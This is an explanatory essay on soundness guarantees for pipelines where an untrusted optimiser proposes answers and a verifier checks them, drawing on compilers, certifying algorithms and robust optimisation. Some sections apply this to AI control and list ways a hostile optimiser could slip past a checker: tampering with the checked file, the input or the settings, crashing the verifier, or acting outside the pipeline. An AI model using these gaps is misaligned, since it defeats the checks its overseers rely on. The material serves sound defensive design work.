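# Soundness guarantees for pipelines in which an optimiser proposes and a verifier checks

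## Proposing and checking: the parts and the terms

A propose-and-check pipeline has two components. One searches for answers, and the other tests each proposed answer against a written requirement. Only answers that pass leave the pipeline. Some compilers, graph algorithm libraries and computer-assisted proofs in mathematics use this design, as do several proposals for controlling AI systems. It lets a user trust the answer without trusting the search that produced it.

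Factoring is a simple example. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 91 takes a search, in which 2, 3 and 5 fail before 7 works. Checking the answer, 7 × 13, takes one multiplication, and the result is the same whether the pair came from trial division, a lucky guess or a buggy program. The difference in work is trivial for 91, but for numbers hundreds of digits long it is so large that RSA encryption relies on it.

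In the example, a search that tries divisors in order from 1 will first find 1 × 91, and a checker that only multiplies will accept it. If the written requirement was just "two whole numbers whose product is 91", the checker is correct, but the requirement doesn't capture what the user wanted. If the requirement also said that neither number may be 1, and the programmer forgot to code that test, the checker is wrong.

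Programmers do forget such tests. The algorithm library LEDA had a one-page checker for matchings (a matching is a set of edges in a graph, no two of which share an endpoint) that never tested whether the proposed edges belonged to the graph. The omission was found only when the checker was being formalised for *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013).

### The parts of a pipeline

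The *optimiser* searches for answers, and the analysis assumes nothing about its reliability or intentions. Each output it proposes is a *candidate*, such as the pair (7, 13). The *specification* is the exact condition that a returned output must satisfy. In this example, the output must be a pair (*a*, *b*) of whole numbers greater than 1 such that *a* × *b* = 91. The *verifier* checks each candidate against the specification and accepts or rejects it. A *false acceptance* occurs when the verifier accepts a candidate that violates the specification.

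The *fallback* is what the pipeline does when the verifier accepts nothing. It can take a default action or give no answer. For example, a factoring pipeline might print "no factors found". That message does not mean the number is prime, because the pipeline also prints it when the optimiser proposes nothing.

A pipeline that should also be able to return "prime" needs something more, because no single multiplication shows that factors do not exist. It can use a *certificate*, which is extra data, such as a proof, that comes with a candidate and makes it easier to check. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (2026) describes a test of whether two 16-bit numbers, each at most 65,535, can multiply to the prime 2³¹ − 1. (The size limit rules out 1 × (2³¹ − 1), just as "greater than 1" rules out 1 × 91.) A general-purpose logic solver returned "no" and produced a 2.8-megabyte refutation. A second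 program expanded this into an 11.8-megabyte version that is easier to check, which a formally verified checker processed in seconds. Neither the solver nor the expanding program has to be correct, because their mistakes can make the check fail but cannot make a false refutation pass.

The same asymmetry appears with sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of compare-and-swap steps that sort any input of a given length. Finding the fewest steps needed is a long-standing problem. A network with a given number of steps shows that this number is enough, but proving that no smaller network exists requires a certificate. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) describes a search that produces such a certificate for a much simpler, verified program to check.

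That work also gives the name *trusted base* to all the code, hardware and assumptions that must be right for the guarantee to hold. In the factoring pipeline, the trusted base includes the multiplication routine, the test that excludes 1, the processor that runs them and the wording of the specification, but not the search.

### Sound, complete, optimal, robust

Soundness is a property of the verifier. Write *V* for the verifier and *S* for the specification. Then *V* is *sound* if, for every candidate *y*,

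$$V \text{ accepts } y \;\Rightarrow\; y \text{ satisfies } S.$$

A pipeline is sound if every answer it returns satisfies *S*. A sound verifier guarantees this as long as the pipeline returns only answers that the verifier has accepted.

*Completeness* is the converse: the verifier accepts everything that satisfies *S*. A verifier can easily be sound without being complete. One that rejects every candidate is sound but useless. A more realistic example is a factoring verifier whose programmer allowed only one digit per factor. It rejects 7 × 13, so it is incomplete, but it never accepts a wrong pair. Designers sometimes give up completeness on purpose to keep soundness. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) describes an optimiser for programs in Scratch, a teaching language, with a checker that is incomplete because it rejects whatever it cannot verify.

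A returned answer is *optimal* relative to an objective if no permitted output scores better. Suppose a user wants to factor 105 into two whole numbers greater than 1 that are as close together as possible. The candidates are 3 × 35, 5 × 21 and 7 × 15. A sound pipeline may return 3 × 35, because the verifier doesn't compare it with 7 × 15.

The optimiser may have worked on a *relaxed objective*, an easier version of the user's problem that drops constraints or replaces them with penalties. If it drops the whole-number condition when factorising 91, the closest pair of factors is about 9.54 × 9.54. This rounds to 10 × 10, which the verifier rejects because the product is 100. A bad relaxed objective wastes effort or yields a worse answer, but it doesn't change which answers are correct.

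A user who needs the best answer can write that into the specification, but the certificate must then show that no better answer exists. This is easy for some problems. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity under linear limits. Every such problem has a partner, called its dual, and a solution to the dual serves as the certificate, because if it has the same objective value as a solution to the original problem, both are optimal.

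A *robust candidate* satisfies its requirement under every perturbation in a stated set, so a claim of robustness is meaningful only if it specifies both the requirement and the set. Suppose a builder needs a plot of at least 80 square metres and marks out 7 metres by 13. If each side may come out up to half a metre short, the smallest possible area is 6.5 × 12.5 = 81.25 square metres, so the candidate is robust. If each side may come out up to a full metre short, the smallest possible area is 6 × 12 = 72 square metres, so the same candidate is not robust.

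Computing the exact worst case is often too hard, so a verifier may use an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every behaviour that can occur and possibly some that cannot. A verifier that could only place the area of the half-metre plot between 75 and 95 would reject the plot, so it would lose completeness but remain sound.

### From proving the program to checking its answers

The habit of checking an answer instead of the method is old. McConnell and colleagues trace it to al-Khwarizmi, whose book on algebra contained a partial check for multiplications. A theory of it for computer programs starts with Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*. Their setting is a program *P* that is supposed to compute a function *f*, and a user who has run it on one input *x*. A checker is a second program, which makes random choices and may run *P* again on other inputs.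 It has to meet two conditions:

- if *P* is correct on every input, the checker accepts with high probability;
- if *P*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*), the checker rejects with high probability.

When *P* is right on *x* but wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject. A correct answer can therefore fail the check because of a bug elsewhere in the program, so the guarantee is narrower than completeness as defined above. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) notes that such checkers may also take longer than the original computation, because they rerun the program on modified inputs, as the one for matrix rank does.

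Compilers were the next big application. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions and rearranges the program heavily to make it fast, so its bugs are hard to see. *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler* (Necula and Lee, 1998) describes Touchstone, a compiler for a type-safe subset of C, and a certifier that checks its output. For each function in the output, a formula generator computes a logical formula that has a proof exactly when the code is type-safe and memory-safe. A prover then looks for a proof, and a simple proof checker checks it. Only the formula generator and the proof checker have to be correct.

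One of Necula and Lee's examples is a loop that adds up an array. Their compiler, Touchstone, removes the run-time check that each read stays inside the array, so the certifier has to prove that every read does. To make this feasible, the compiler attaches hints about what holds at the start of each pass through the loop, and the certifier has to prove those too. Machine code that safely computes the wrong sum can still pass, because Necula and Lee chose not to check that the source and target programs are equivalent.

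Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman aimed to meet that stronger requirement in *Translation Validation*, published the same year. After every run of the compiler, an analyser compares the source program with the generated code. It produces either a proof script showing that the code correctly implements the source or a counterexample in which the two behave differently. A proof checker then checks the script. This checker is simple enough for a person to verify almost by reading it.

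The fourth strand came out of algorithm design. Mehlhorn and Näher's LEDA library had a planarity test that declared some planar graphs non-planar. (A graph is planar if one can draw it without edges crossing.) The algorithm was known to be correct, but the implementation had a mistake. Their remedy was the certifying algorithm, which returns a certificate with every answer. The standard teaching example is deciding whether one can colour the vertices of a graph with two colours so that every edge joins different colours. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, while a certifying one returns the colouring for yes and a cycle with an odd number of edges for no. Such a cycle proves that no two-colouring exists, because colours must alternate along it and some vertex would need both.

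McConnell and colleagues state the general condition as follows. Let φ(*x*) be what the input must satisfy, ψ(*x*, *y*) what the output *y* must satisfy, and *W*(*x*, *y*, *w*) the test that the checker applies to input, output and certificate *w*. Then

$$\varphi(x) \wedge W(x,y,w) \;\Rightarrow\; \psi(x,y),$$

and both the test and the proof of this implication have to be simple. They stress that a user need not know why a certificate always exists. In the colouring example, every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle, and that theorem explains why the program can always justify a "no". The soundness of the check does not depend on it. The demand for simplicity also separates them from Blum and Kannan, who allowed any polynomial-time checker and assumed it correct.

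All four strands check each of a program's outputs instead of proving once that the program is correct. The practical reason, given by Pnueli and colleagues, is that a compiler's correctness proof has to be redone after even a minor revision, so it tends to freeze the design. The one-off proof also takes a lot of work. CompCert, a C compiler built for verification from the start, runs to about 100,000 lines and took an estimated six person-years, according to figures collected by Krijnen, Swierstra and colleagues (2025) in *A Layered Certifying Compiler Architecture*. They instead built a certifier to check each output of the compiler for Plinth, a language for financial contracts on a blockchain, while other people were still changing that compiler. Their specification for one compiler pass, which replaces names by their definitions, permits any choice of which names to replace, so the compiler's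 developers can choose differently without changing the certifier.

In the Scratch optimiser, the guarantee does not depend on 5,352 of the 9,921 lines of deployed Python. Those lines include the optimising code, which can be made more aggressive without adding to what a reviewer must trust.

A proof about the whole program guarantees a correct answer on every valid input, while per-output checking guarantees only that no wrong answer is accepted, and it may leave the user with the fallback. The checker itself must also be shown to be correct. *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) describes this problem. The researchers had logged the results of a huge search and written an independent Java program that rechecked the log in just over six hours, but they realised that a sceptic could question that program too, and any program written to check it. They ended the regress by proving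 a checker correct in the proof assistant Coq, which is still program verification, but of a program that does not perform the search.

### A proposer more capable than its designers

McConnell and colleagues observed that a certificate lets people use algorithms too complicated for them to understand. They had in mind programs with accidental bugs. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents that reason and act, applied the idea to a harder case, in which the proposer is intelligent and may be more so than the people who built it. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with a component that is "intelligent but not fully trusted". The component suggests actions, and the agent takes one only with a valid proof that the action does at least as well as a default. The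 default can be to do nothing, which they call "at least unlikely to destroy the world".

The usual grounds for trusting a component are weak for the optimiser. Its designers cannot foresee its proposals in detail, because if they could, they would hardly need it. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares) takes up this problem for an agent that has to reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. Testing also gives limited assurance. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, a research programme for the British funding agency ARIA, argues that a finite set of test questions can reveal a problem, but that finding none is little evidence about inputs outside the set. He proposes that AI models produce proof certificates for a formally verified checker to examine. The checker can be much weaker than whatever found the proof, just as a person who could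 never factor a large number can still multiply two given factors.

Some things people want to check do not have this form. *How to Avoid Debate*, a study of weak verifiers that face a single powerful AI model, points out that earlier results on such proofs do not apply directly when the computation relies on human judgment or an outside database.

A faulty compiler hits a gap in its checker only by accident, but a capable optimiser is likely to find one because it searches hard for anything the verifier will accept. This can happen even if the optimiser wasn't designed to exploit gaps. For example, if a verifier for factorisations of 91 checks only the product, trial division starting from 1 will return 1 × 91 before it reaches 7. The definition of soundness therefore covers every candidate, including those that no ordinary program would propose.

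## What the guarantee says and when it holds

The guarantee is a short theorem. Write *x* for the input, *y* for a candidate and *c* for its certificate, which may be empty. *V*(*x*, *y*, *c*) = 1 means that the verifier accepts, and *S*(*x*, *y*) means that *y* satisfies the specification for input *x*. There are two premises:

1. For every *x*, *y* and *c*, if *V*(*x*, *y*, *c*) = 1, then *S*(*x*, *y*).
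2. If the pipeline returns *y* on input *x*, then *V*(*x*, *y*, *c*) = 1 for some *c*.

The conclusion is that every *y* the pipeline returns on input *x* satisfies *S*(*x*, *y*).

To prove it, suppose the pipeline returns *y* on input *x*. Then the verifier accepted *y* with some certificate *c*, by premise 2, so *S*(*x*, *y*) holds by premise 1.

The optimiser appears nowhere in the premises or the proof. It could be a well-written program, a random number generator or an adversary who has read the verifier's source code. The number of attempts is also irrelevant, because premise 1 covers all candidates at once, so a billion attempts are no more likely than one to get a wrong answer through. (This changes if the verifier accepts wrong answers with some small probability, since each attempt is then another chance.)

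McConnell and colleagues also state the contrapositive of premise 1: if *y* violates the specification, no certificate exists that would make the verifier accept it. A dishonest optimiser therefore cannot find a misleading certificate, however long it searches. They conclude that tampering with the program that produces the answers does not matter, because either the check fails or the user still gets a correct answer.

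The theorem covers only the answers that the pipeline returns, each considered separately. It doesn't guarantee that the pipeline will find an answer, so a factoring pipeline that returned 7 × 13 for 91 may find nothing for 93. It also doesn't guarantee that outputs are safe in combination, so two outputs that each satisfy *S* may still do harm together.

A version of the theorem for compilers comes from Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, which describes CompCert. Here *x* is the source program, *y* is the compiled code, and *S* requires the code to preserve the behaviour of the source. Take any compiler *Comp*, which returns either code or an error, and any validator *Validate*, which compares source and code. Then define a new compiler:

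$$Comp'(x) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } Comp(x) = y \text{ and } Validate(x,y) = \text{true} \\ \text{Error} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If *Validate* has a formal soundness proof, then *Comp′* meets the same definition of "verified" as a compiler whose own code has been proved correct, and *Comp* needs no proof. A compiler that always returns an error also meets the definition, so Leroy leaves it to ordinary testing to show whether a compiler succeeds on the programs people care about.

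### Soundness on every candidate

A verifier can violate premise 1 and still look sound on typical candidates. Suppose the task is to sort a list, and the specification requires the output to be in order and to contain exactly the elements of the input. McConnell and colleagues describe the common pitfall of checking only the order. Ordinary sorting programs rearrange elements without dropping any, so this verifier would look sound when tested on them. But an empty list is also in order, so an optimiser that always returns one will pass every time.

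Gaps like this can remain for years. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder explain that nobody notices access-control errors that would permit improper access, because normal use does not include attempts at it. They recommend keeping such mechanisms small enough to inspect line by line.

A pipeline whose verifier has a low error rate can still return wrong answers almost every time, so a low error rate can't replace soundness. Suppose there are a trillion candidates, of which ten are correct, and the verifier wrongly accepts one in a million of the others. It would then accept about a million wrong candidates. An optimiser that draws candidates at random, without targeting the verifier's weaknesses, and stops at the first one accepted will need about a million draws. Its answer will almost certainly be wrong, because only about one in 100,000 accepted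 candidates is correct.

Premise 1 can also fail because of the input. Binary search looks for a number in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the range where it could be. When the number is absent, the certificate is a pair of neighbouring entries, one smaller than the number and one larger, which proves absence if the array is sorted. In the unsorted array (1, 9, 4), however, the neighbours 1 and 9 form such a certificate for 4, even though 4 is present. The verifier could check that the array is sorted, but McConnell and colleagues point out that this generally takes time proportional to the array's length, which would remove the speed advantage of binary search. The usual choice is to weaken the specification to "if the array is sorted, the answer is correct". The theorem then holds, but someone else has to make sure that the array is sorted.

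### Between the check and the outside world

Premise 2 can fail in several ways even when the verifier is sound, although it looks as if a single "if" statement could enforce it.

The guarantee holds only if the user receives the same object that the verifier checked. Suppose the optimiser gives the verifier a file name instead of the answer. The file contains 7 × 13 when the verifier reads it, but the optimiser changes it to 1 × 91 before the user opens it. The remedy is to copy the candidate to a place where the optimiser cannot write, then check and release that copy.

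The input must also be protected from the optimiser. If the optimiser can change the 91 to 15, the verifier will accept 3 × 5. A sorting program that works in place overwrites its input, so a later check for missing elements may compare the output with itself. According to McConnell and colleagues, the checker can keep a private copy of the input, or it can prevent or monitor changes to it, for example by letting the sorting program move elements only through a trusted swap operation. For binary search, the checker has to use the second method, because copying a long array takes far longer than searching it.

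The object checked and the object used can also differ without tampering, if something translates the output after the check. In the version of CompCert that Leroy describes, the proof ends at an abstract representation of PowerPC assembly code, which unverified programs then print, assemble and link. An unverified parser also processes the programmer's text before the first verified step. Dalrymple recognises a similar gap for neural networks. One of his programme's stretch goals is software that packages a network for deployment with high assurance that the package computes exactly the function that was verified.

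The guarantee also requires that no candidate leave the pipeline without passing the check. Suppose a factoring pipeline logs rejected candidates for debugging, and another program reads its answers from that log. That program will use 1 × 91 even though the verifier rejected it.

Computer security researchers worked out this condition early. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, describes a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of permissions. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. If the designers exempt a program from the check, that program becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standards.

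Anderson applies this to a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write files, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off. If the operating system is counted as part of the checking mechanism, the mechanism is far too large for anyone to analyse completely, because the operating system and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

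The theorem applies only if proposing candidates is the optimiser's only way to affect the outside world. An optimiser that can act in other ways while it searches could do harm that the verifier never checks. For example, an AI agent with internet access might attack another organisation's computers to find out how the verifier works, and a check on the agent's final answer would not cover that attack.

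Checking a candidate can itself allow it to do harm. If the candidates are programs and the verifier tests them by running them, a hostile program can delete files before the verifier can reject it. Necula and Lee's certifier avoids this by never executing the code. It first confirms that the code contains only instructions it recognises and that every jump lands inside the code. It then steps through the code using symbols in place of actual values and, at each memory access, records a condition that the prover must establish.

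A hostile candidate may also be so large that the verifier runs out of memory and crashes. The pipeline remains sound if it treats a crash as a rejection, although it loses an answer. If it instead releases every candidate that the verifier has not rejected, it will release this one without a completed check.

Finally, the optimiser must not be able to change the verifier or the specification. Suppose the factoring verifier reads the smallest permitted factor from a settings file that the optimiser can edit. If the optimiser changes that value from 2 to 1, then 1 × 91 passes, and the verifier correctly enforces a requirement that the user never chose. Anderson extends the condition to the tools that build the checking mechanism, since a compiler or linker could insert a hidden way around it. His panel wanted these tools either certified free of "trap doors" or used only where someone can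 check their output independently.

### When no candidate passes

The theorem as stated allows the pipeline to return nothing. If the pipeline instead falls back on a default action, the verifier does not check that action, so the theorem needs an extra premise about it. Let *d*(*x*) be the default for input *x*. If *S*(*x*, *d*(*x*)) holds for every *x*, then every output satisfies *S*, whether it came from the optimiser or the fallback.

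A fallback can easily break the guarantee. For example, a programmer might have the pipeline return the closest rejected candidate to avoid an empty answer. For 91, that could be the 10 × 10 obtained by rounding the relaxed solution, which the verifier correctly rejected.

The default must satisfy *S* on every input, including those where the search normally succeeds, because the optimiser can trigger the default on any input by proposing nothing or only candidates that the verifier rejects. If the default satisfies *S* only on hard problems, a malicious optimiser can cause a violation on an easy one.

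Saltzer and Schroeder recommend "fail-safe defaults" for access control: a system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to grant it. This works when a refusal cannot violate the specification. They also list denial of use, in which an intruder stops a legitimate user from reaching information, as one of three kinds of security violation. If the specification also forbids denial of use, refusing everyone is not a valid fallback.

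A system that has to keep running, such as one that balances an electricity grid, may not be able to withhold its output. Dalrymple therefore calls for a backup policy that takes over when the system cannot verify the main one. The backup should have stronger guarantees of meeting the safety specification across a wider variety of situations, and he accepts that it will do the task less well.

### How testing and training guarantees differ

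Testing uses a sample of a program's behaviour to infer the rest. A program that fails on one random input in a thousand still has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random tests, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Even that calculation relies on two assumptions that the theorem does not need, namely that users' inputs resemble the test inputs and that the program behaves the same way when it is being tested.

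A clean result is also hard to interpret when the tester is trying to break the system. Anderson describes "tiger teams", groups that try to break into computer systems to test their security. Every known team had succeeded at the time. A flaw shows that the system is insecure, but if a team finds none, he writes, one can say only that the system's security is unknown, because the result depends so much on who was on the team. Dalrymple adds that users can build an AI model into larger programs that call it repeatedly, which creates far more operating conditions than a tester can try.

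Conventional testing is also limited because the tester must already know the right answers. McConnell and colleagues note that this is awkward for the first algorithm to solve a problem, or for one so much faster than older algorithms that the older ones can supply answers only for small inputs. With a verifier, every run is a test, even on inputs that nobody has solved before.

Guarantees about a training process concern how the optimiser was produced. A typical result in learning theory is that, with high probability, a trained model's average error will be small on new inputs from the same source as its training data. The average can be small even if a few outputs are terrible, and the result no longer applies if the inputs start coming from a different source. Premise 1 doesn't involve an average or assume anything about where inputs come from. However, a training guarantee can give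 a reason to expect good candidates, which the theorem cannot do because it holds even for a pipeline that never returns anything.

### Is the theorem trivial?

One objection is that the guarantee is close to a tautology. If only correct answers pass the check, and the pipeline outputs only answers that pass, then of course it outputs only correct answers.

The objection is right about the logic. The proof has two steps, and neither is interesting. The difficulty is in making the premises true, and a bad design can just move that difficulty elsewhere. McConnell and colleagues give two examples of such designs.

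A certificate can be a complete record of the program's run, in which case the verifier confirms that the record is accurate and ends in *y*. This check is easy to carry out, but showing that it is sound requires showing that an accurate run always ends in a correct answer, which amounts to proving the program correct. Alternatively, the verifier can decide whether *S*(*x*, *y*) holds without a certificate. Soundness is then obvious, but for many problems deciding *S* is as hard as solving the original problem, so the verifier is as complicated as the optimiser. A useful certificate avoids both problems. For example, an odd cycle in a graph is easy to check, and it is easy to see why a graph that contains one has no two-colouring.

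McConnell and colleagues also prove that any deterministic program with a formal correctness proof can in principle certify its answers. The program attaches its own text, the proof and a record of the run to each answer, which increases the running time by at most a constant factor. They admit that the construction is impractical, since certificates are meant to help when a full correctness proof is infeasible. Still, it shows that certifying answers is in principle never harder than proving the whole program correct.

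The theorem is useful in practice because it moves trust from a large component to a small one. Leroy states explicitly that verifying a validator is an attractive alternative to verifying a compiler only if the validator is smaller and simpler. McConnell and colleagues report that in LEDA, the program that finds largest matchings has 280 lines and its checker has 26, while the planarity test has 900 lines and its checkers have 130. The gain was much smaller in the Scratch optimiser described earlier, where nearly half of the code remains trusted.

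For each compilation step, CompCert's developers chose either to prove the optimising code correct or to leave it untrusted and check its output with a verified validator. They used validators for instruction scheduling and lazy code motion (which moves calculations to avoid repeating them), and proved the code correct for constant propagation and the removal of repeated subexpressions.

A checker's line count also omits the code it relies on. LEDA's checkers use basic code for lists, graphs and simple graph algorithms, which must be correct too. Even a short checker can be wrong, and LEDA's matching checker once failed to test whether the edges belonged to the graph.

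The specification is also part of the trusted base, and it can be much larger than the program that enforces it. The specification for factoring takes one line. For an AI system that controls part of an electricity grid, Dalrymple wants a specification that refers to a mathematical model of the system's surroundings. He says that teams of people must audit that model because the whole certification depends on it. The proof checker in such a pipeline could be tiny, but users would still have to trust the model. Whether that is better than trusting the AI depends on whether people can audit a model of that size.

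## Relaxed objectives: losing optimality without losing soundness

A sound pipeline with a relaxed objective can miss a better answer, but it cannot return a wrong one. With some kinds of relaxation, it can also prove a limit on how far its answer falls short of the best permitted one.

### The worst-case problem

Many specifications require an answer to stay within a limit whatever happens inside a stated range. A bridge, for example, must hold under any load up to 40 tonnes. Write *f*(*y*) for the score of an answer *y*, *U* for the set of perturbations, and *g*(*y*, *u*) for the amount by which *y* exceeds its limit under perturbation *u*. The true problem is

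$$\max_y \; f(y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(y,u) \le 0 \;\text{ for every } u \in U.$$

If *U* is an interval, this problem has infinitely many constraints. They all hold exactly when the largest value of *g*(*y*, *u*) over *U* is at most zero, so that single constraint can replace them. The NEOS Guide's *Robust Optimization* gives this as the usual rewriting in the linear case, and it works here too. However, evaluating the new constraint requires solving a second optimisation problem, over *u*, for every *y* the search tries. *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) describes such problems as a game in which a decision maker chooses a solution and an adversary then chooses the worst scenario for that solution.

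The whole problem can be hard even when the adversary's choice is easy to work out. Suppose a driver's route has five stages with two roads at each. Rain delays one road of each pair and frost delays the other, by 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 minutes at the five stages. A driver who knows the weather can take the clear road every time and have no delay. A driver who must fix the route in advance, and wants the smallest worst-case delay, has to split the five numbers into two groups with totals as equal as possible. The best split is 8 + 7 against 6 + 5 + 4, for a worst case of 15 minutes. Taking the delays from largest to smallest and adding each to the group with the smaller total gives 17 against 13. This is the partition problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

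The difficulty also depends on the shape of *U*. *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* discusses "budgeted" sets, in which the adversary has a limited budget for raising costs. If an algorithm can find the best combination in polynomial time when the costs are known, then an algorithm can also do so against a budgeted adversary. But a designer who adopts a budgeted set for convenience changes the specification. For example, a route planned for at most two delays has no guarantee in rain, which causes up to five. Relaxing only the optimiser's problem avoids this, because the verifier still checks each candidate against the original set.

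### Three easier problems

One option is to loosen the constraints. The optimiser might enforce the limit for only a few sampled perturbations, or drop a whole-number condition, as in the search that found 9.54 × 9.54 for 91. The loosened problem permits every output the original did, plus some new ones, so its best output may violate the specification. If that output satisfies the specification, it is also optimal for the original problem, because it scores at least as well as every output the original constraints permit.

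Another approach is to optimise only the nominal case, fixing *u* at its expected value and ignoring the rest of *U*. If the expected value belongs to *U*, this is an extreme form of loosening, because it keeps only one perturbation out of many. The answers tend to be fragile because an optimiser usually improves the score until some constraint stops it. The answer then lies exactly at the nominal limit, and a small perturbation in the wrong direction pushes it past that limit.

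The optimiser can also turn the constraints into penalties. It then maximises *f*(*y*) − *λp*(*y*), where *p*(*y*) measures how badly *y* violates the constraints and the weight *λ* sets how much violations count. If the weight is too small, violating a constraint can raise the penalised score. A large weight discourages violations, but some penalties allow small ones at any weight, and others keep the search out of part of the permitted range. It is impossible to tell from the penalised score alone which of these has happened.

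None of these choices affects soundness. (A verifier may also simplify its own calculation, but there every error must be on the side of rejection.)

### A worked example

Suppose the task is to maximise a single number *x* subject to

$$a x \le 1 \quad \text{for all } a \in [0.8,\, 1.2].$$

For positive *x*, the product *ax* is largest when *a* = 1.2, so the verifier needs only one multiplication to check a candidate against the entire interval. The best permitted value of *x* is 1/1.2 ≈ 0.833.

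An optimiser that assumes *a* = 1 proposes *x* = 1.0. The verifier rejects it, because 1.2 × 1.0 = 1.2. The optimiser reduces its proposal to 0.9, which also fails, because 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. It then proposes 0.8, which the verifier accepts, because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. The pipeline returns 0.8, which is correct for every *a* in the interval and 4% below the optimum.

A search that kept halving the interval between the rejected 0.9 and the accepted 0.8 would get closer. It would try 0.85, which fails, and then 0.825, which passes and is only 1% below the optimum.

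Suppose the optimiser instead uses a penalty, maximising *x* minus *λ* times the square of the worst-case excess, max(0, 1.2*x* − 1). The maximum is at about 0.868 with *λ* = 10 and about 0.837 with *λ* = 100, and the verifier rejects both. It would reject the exact maximum for every finite weight, because close to the limit the squared excess grows more slowly than *x* does. To pass, the optimiser has to propose a value slightly below the one that maximises its penalised objective.

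### The price of robustness

Even a perfect search would leave part of the gap between 1.0 and 0.8, because that part comes from the specification. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) defines the *price of robustness* as the performance that a robust solution loses in the nominal scenario because it also guards against all the others. The term comes from Bertsimas and Sim, who also introduced budgeted sets. In the example, the nominal optimum is 1.0 and the robust optimum is 0.833, so the price of robustness is about 0.167. The remaining 0.033 is lost because the search did not find the robust optimum.

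A user who wants a better answer needs to know which of the two losses is larger. Improving the optimiser can recover at most 0.033 here. To recover more, the user would have to accept a smaller set of perturbations. With *a* in [0.9, 1.1], the optimum rises to 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909 and the loss from requiring robustness falls to about 0.091, but the answer is wrong if *a* turns out to be 1.2. Whoever writes the specification should make this choice, because it determines what the guarantee covers.

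### Proving how close an answer is

In practice nobody knows the robust optimum in advance, so the user cannot calculate the shortfall directly but can bound it using the loosened problem. The loosened problem permits every solution the true problem permits, so its optimum is at least as high. The nominal optimum of 1.0 is therefore an upper bound, and a user who holds the answer 0.8 knows that it is at most 0.2 below the best possible. The bound is loose, because the true shortfall is 0.033. Most of the 0.2 is the value lost by requiring robustness, which the nominal problem ignores. If the loosened problem also enforces the constraint at *a* = 1.1, the upper bound falls to 0.909 and the provable gap to 0.109.

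The upper bound has to be the proven optimum of the relaxed problem. The best value a search found is not enough, because the search might have stopped early at a lower value, such as 0.7.

A penalised objective gives no such bound in general. Suppose the optimiser maximises *x* − 10 max(0, 1.2*x* − 0.9), where the penalty starts below the real limit to leave a safety margin. The maximum is 0.75, at *x* = 0.75, and the verifier accepts that candidate. But 0.75 isn't an upper bound on the user's objective, *x*, because *x* = 0.8 is also permitted. A penalty that is zero on every permitted output does give a bound, provided that someone proves what the global maximum of the penalised problem is. Many penalty methods are popular because they work with searches that find only a local maximum.

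#### Bounds from duality

Duality gives a systematic way to find upper bounds that a verifier can check. In the example, multiplying both sides of 1.2*x* ≤ 1 by 5/6 gives *x* ≤ 5/6, or about 0.833. The multiplier 5/6 is the certificate for this bound, and checking it takes one line of arithmetic. In a larger linear problem, the certificate has one non-negative multiplier for each "at most" constraint, and adding up the multiplied constraints gives an upper bound on the objective.

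The optimiser can supply these multipliers without being trusted. If the verifier does the multiplication itself, poor multipliers can give a weak bound or no bound, but not a false one. The pipeline then proposes and checks twice, once for the answer and once for the bound. If the verifier does not check the bound, a faulty optimiser could report 0.8 as optimal when it is not, even though the answer would still meet the specification.

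If a linear problem has an optimum, the best multipliers give a bound equal to it. Requiring whole-number solutions can leave a difference between the bound and the optimum, called the *duality gap*. Suppose a hiker can carry 10 kg and wants to pack the most valuable load from three items: a tent (6 kg, worth £12), a stove (5 kg, £8) and a lamp (4 kg, £6). The tent and the lamp together weigh 10 kg and are worth £18.

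Charging £1.60 for every kilogram packed gives an upper bound. For a packing within the limit, the charges total at most £16. After its charge, the tent has £2.40 of value left, the stove has none, and the lamp is worth 40 pence less than its charge. No packing within the limit can therefore be worth more than £16 + £2.40 = £18.40. No other charge per kilogram gives a smaller upper bound, so a gap of 40 pence remains even though the packing is optimal.

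#### Branch-and-bound

*Branch-and-bound* closes such gaps by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately. Here the cases are packing the stove and leaving it at home.

- Without the stove, a charge of £1.50 per kilogram gives a bound of £15 + £3 = £18.
- With the stove, 5 kg of capacity remains. A charge of £2 per kilogram gives a bound of £10 for the other items, and the stove adds £8, for a total of £18.

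Every packing falls into one of these cases, so £18 is optimal. A verifier can confirm this from the list of cases and the charge used in each, and doesn't need the reason for splitting on the stove.

Choosing well is very important in a large problem, because a good early packing lets the algorithm discard cases whose bounds are no better, and a good split tightens the bounds sooner. Suppose a bad heuristic had started with the stove and the lamp, worth £14. The algorithm could not yet have discarded either case and would have had to find the £18 packing during the search, so it would have reached the same answer later. If it had to stop early, it could still report the best packing so far and the highest remaining bound. The difference between them is a proven limit on how far that packing is from optimal.

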